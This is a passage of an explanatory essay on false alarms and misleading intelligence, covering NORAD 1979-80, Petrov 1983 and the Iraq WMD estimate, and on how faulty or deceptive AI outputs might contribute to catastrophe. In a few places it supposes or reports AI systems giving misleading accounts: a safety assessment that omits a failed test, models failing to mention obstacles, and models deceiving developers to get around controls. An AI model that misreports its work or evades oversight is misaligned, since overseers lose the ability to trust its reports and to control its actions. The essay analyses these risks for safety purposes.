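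One account suggests a narrower escape. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with news of about 250 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Podvig links it to the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began around that hour. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the details may not be exact.

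### Five missiles in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a centre near Moscow that checked warnings from a new Soviet satellite system. The system reported a missile launch from a base in Montana, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors because the sun, the satellite and the missile base were almost in line near the equinox.

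Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) gives two reasons for his doubts. His briefings had always described an American attack as massive, and nobody would start a war with five missiles. Soviet ground radars also showed nothing. The radar evidence was probably weaker than this suggests, because by Forden and colleagues' figures the radars could detect a missile only about 15 minutes before it landed, compared with about 30 for the satellites. They would have shown nothing during Petrov's ten minutes even in a real attack. His decision therefore depended more on judgment than the American ones did. He was well placed to make it because he worked on the system's software and knew that it had gone into service before it was ready.

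Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they say that he saved the world. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed the warning, and Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before firing back. But Petrov could not be sure what his superiors would do if he confirmed an attack.

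| Alarm | Source of the false warning | Evidence against it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Simulated attack on live displays | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Rejected in under 6 minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Sensors detected nothing; posts saw different numbers | Doubted within minutes; alert ended after 33 |
| September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Only five missiles; radars silent | About 10 minutes to decide |

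In all three cases, somebody had a specific reason to doubt the warning and enough time to act on that doubt. The American officers had much better evidence than Petrov, because their warning system let them compare two kinds of sensor. The Soviet Union apparently also learned the value of a second source, and the next year it began using another satellite that viewed the American bases from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both at once.

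### Why the Iraq estimate passed so many reviews

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. These estimates are the agencies' most authoritative assessments, and several agencies review each one before publication. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor an active nuclear programme.

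The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry that reported to the president in 2005, gives a better explanation than lack of time for why the agencies' reviews failed where Petrov succeeded in minutes. The agencies had weeks to write the estimate and years to study Iraq, but the claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not give the Americans direct access to him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

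A hundred reports from one person provide no more independent confirmation than one report does. The commission noticed a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence briefing, where frequent reports on a topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all had the same source.

Three other people each provided one report that seemed to support Curveball. One of them later recanted. The agencies identified another as a fabricator in May 2002 and issued a notice about him, but nobody withdrew his original report, and analysts began using it again two months later. Serious doubts about Curveball himself arose before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. Powell was trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but nobody told him about these doubts.

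The agencies also failed to check documents that described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The US embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002. When the International Atomic Energy Agency examined them the following year, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A simple check would have exposed the forgery, as it would an invented citation.

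The most important difference between the Iraq case and the missile alarms was how people interpreted a lack of evidence. If hundreds of missiles were in the air, satellites would detect them, so a blank screen was strong evidence against an attack. Iraq had successfully hidden weapons programmes before 1991, so analysts treated missing or contradictory evidence as a sign that it was hiding them again. When Iraq said, truthfully, that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission thought that the original suspicion was reasonable, but that analysts had made it almost impossible to disprove.

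People disagree about whether the estimate led to a bad decision, as defined here. President George W. Bush's government might have invaded anyway, and the commission did not have authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence. But the estimate helped persuade people whose support mattered, including members of Congress. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion, and no correction could reverse those deaths.

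### One wrong output and an irreversible decision

An AI error could directly cause a catastrophe if the AI's output influenced a potentially catastrophic decision, the error favoured the dangerous choice, the people responsible lacked or ignored other evidence, and nobody could reverse the decision in time.

Few decisions could lead to catastrophe. The most obvious is whether to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the United States and China agreed that people should keep control of that decision. But Podvig points out that those people would still rely on information that computers had processed. He asks what would have happened in June 1980 if officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a few random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there understood how the system had reached its conclusion.

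An AI summary could also hide the clues that exposed the false alarms. Officers grew suspicious because the display didn't match the satellite data and the numbers made no sense. A system that combined the data into one clear paragraph might remove these inconsistencies, and if every command post received the same paragraph, officers could no longer notice that the posts were seeing different attacks. They could avoid this by keeping the original displays and checking them first. After June 1980, SAC introduced a similar check, telling its duty officer to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's under most conditions before alerting the crews.

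Some irreversible decisions involve AI itself. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. If an AI tool wrote the safety assessment and left out a failed test, the company might publish a dangerous model without knowing it was dangerous. Whether this led to a catastrophe would depend on what the model could do and who used it.

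The four conditions are unlikely to all hold at once unless an organisation has removed its independent evidence and its chance to reverse the decision. This route to catastrophe is therefore fairly easy to block by design, but a low error rate is not much of a safeguard on its own, since NORAD's chip sent correct messages almost all the time.

### Many small errors that weaken institutions

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slower route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until an otherwise manageable shock makes it collapse. Her examples of these disruptions include manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption. Most of these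 are not mistakes, so faulty outputs would be only one cause among several.

The argument holds only if errors keep arising faster than people correct them. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 new errors a year and each year corrects half of all the errors outstanding. The backlog settles at 1,000. If it corrects only a tenth, the backlog still settles, but at 9,000. But if the agency has only enough staff to correct 1,000 errors a year and makes 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 every year without limit. Accumulation is therefore most plausible where the number of people who can correct errors is fixed while AI increases the amount of work, or where AI erodes the ability to correct errors, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

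The errors would also have to weaken institutions that depend on each other. This happened on a limited scale with Horizon, when the Post Office's false figures led courts to convict innocent people. The mortgage ratings before 2008 are a larger example, and the damage built up unnoticed until house prices fell.

The last step, from damaged institutions to collapse, has the least support. Britain's courts survived Horizon, and governments rescued the banks in 2008. The responses to both crises were late and expensive, but they relied on institutions that the errors had not disabled. Kasirzadeh could reply that the next government might be too weak to respond. That is possible, but nobody knows how much damage would cause a collapse, so the theory is hard to test in advance. The evidence supports the possibility of serious and lasting harm better than that of catastrophe.

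### Outputs that are misleading by design

Curveball and the person who forged the Niger documents intended to mislead. AI outputs could also be deliberately misleading if somebody tampers with a system or instructs it to deceive, or if a system has acquired goals that its developers did not intend. People have always had reasons to deceive each other, so human misuse needs little argument, but the possibility of unintended goals is more controversial. OpenAI's finding that its models sometimes fail to mention obstacles is evidence that their reports can mislead, but not that the models plan to mislead.

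For a catastrophe to follow, the deception would also have to get past every check that mattered and stay undetected until someone took an irreversible step. This is not far-fetched where nobody examines the original evidence, since the Niger forgery passed through several agencies even though it was crude. Experience with honest mistakes is a poor guide to errors that someone or something has chosen because they will escape notice.

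### What 60 clean years can show

No faulty output has yet caused a catastrophe. For example, no false alarm has started a nuclear war in more than 60 years. This record is good evidence against a very high risk, but weak evidence that the risk is low.

If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of 60 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 4.9% a year, the highest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, and dividing three by the number of years approximates it.

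| Risk per year | Chance of 60 clean years | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 10% |
| 1% | 55% | 63% |
| 3% | 16% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 99% |

If the risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, 60 years without one would be more likely than not, but a catastrophe would still probably happen within the next century. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone.

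The record for AI agents is far shorter. Three years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 63% on the annual risk, which rules out almost nothing. A million uses without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of about three in a million per use, but only if the uses were independent and the risk constant. Uses are not independent if they rely on the same model. The risk is not constant if organisations keep giving AI more authority, so a million meeting summaries without a catastrophe would be poor evidence about the risk from an agent that controls a power grid.

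### What near misses add

The calculation uses only one fact about each year, whether a catastrophe occurred. Near misses contain much more information. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that US command posts held between January 1979 and June 1980. There were 3,703 routine ones and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, and none led to the highest level, which would have included the president. (GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, but Podvig thinks this is a mistake.)

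Four conferences without further escalation are, on their own, compatible with a 53% chance of escalation each time. Investigators learned much more by asking what had stopped each one from escalating further. They found that the sensors had worked, that SAC had reacted to a single display, and that NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts. NORAD then gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and removed the missile count from the test message.

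After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to quantify such events by estimating how likely each serious fault had been to end in damage to the reactor core. Suppose ten faults in 60 years each left only one working safeguard, which fails one time in 1,000. The expected number of accidents over that period is 0.01, or about one every 6,000 years, which is far more precise than an upper bound of 5% a year. The estimate is only as accurate as the failure rate used for the last safeguard, and it leaves out any route to an accident that nobody has thought of.

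Near misses help prevent accidents only if the people who might repeat the mistake hear about them. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. The plant was running at low power, and no harm resulted. Operators at Three Mile Island, who had not learned of this, made the same mistake 18 months later. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach procedure and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA aircraft hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US government then set up a confidential system, which NASA has run since 1976, for pilots and others to report safety problems. Flying has become much safer since then, although better aircraft and training also contributed.

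A near miss can also make people too confident. After the false alarm of November 1979, Brown told Carter that the events were reassuring overall because people had corrected the error in time. Seven months later, after three more false alerts, he wrote that his confidence in the computers had weakened further and that the situation was very serious. GAO later found that NORAD was still reporting false events after the repairs.

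### Incident reports for AI

Public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news stories, so they miss most errors that organisations catch quietly. Two American states have passed laws requiring companies to report some incidents directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation.

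California's definition covers four kinds of incident. Three require harm to have happened already: death or injury from the theft or alteration of a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control of a model, and harm from a risk that the law classes as catastrophic. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers must report this even if nobody is hurt. From 2027, the emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year, which could let one company learn from another's experience in a way that TWA could not learn from United's.

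Both laws apply to the companies that develop AI, so neither requires a hospital or bank to report a dangerous error that it catches in its own use of a model. Most near misses in offices will therefore go unreported outside the organisation. NORAD similarly kept no record of false data before June 1980, although its staff thought that computers or communications equipment produced it two or three times a year. On 28 May 1980, the faulty chip caused displays at SAC to show 2,020 missiles and those at the backup command centre to show 9,000. The numbers disappeared after about six seconds and no one raised an alert. NORAD began a technical investigation, but it had not found the chip by the first major alarm on 3 June.
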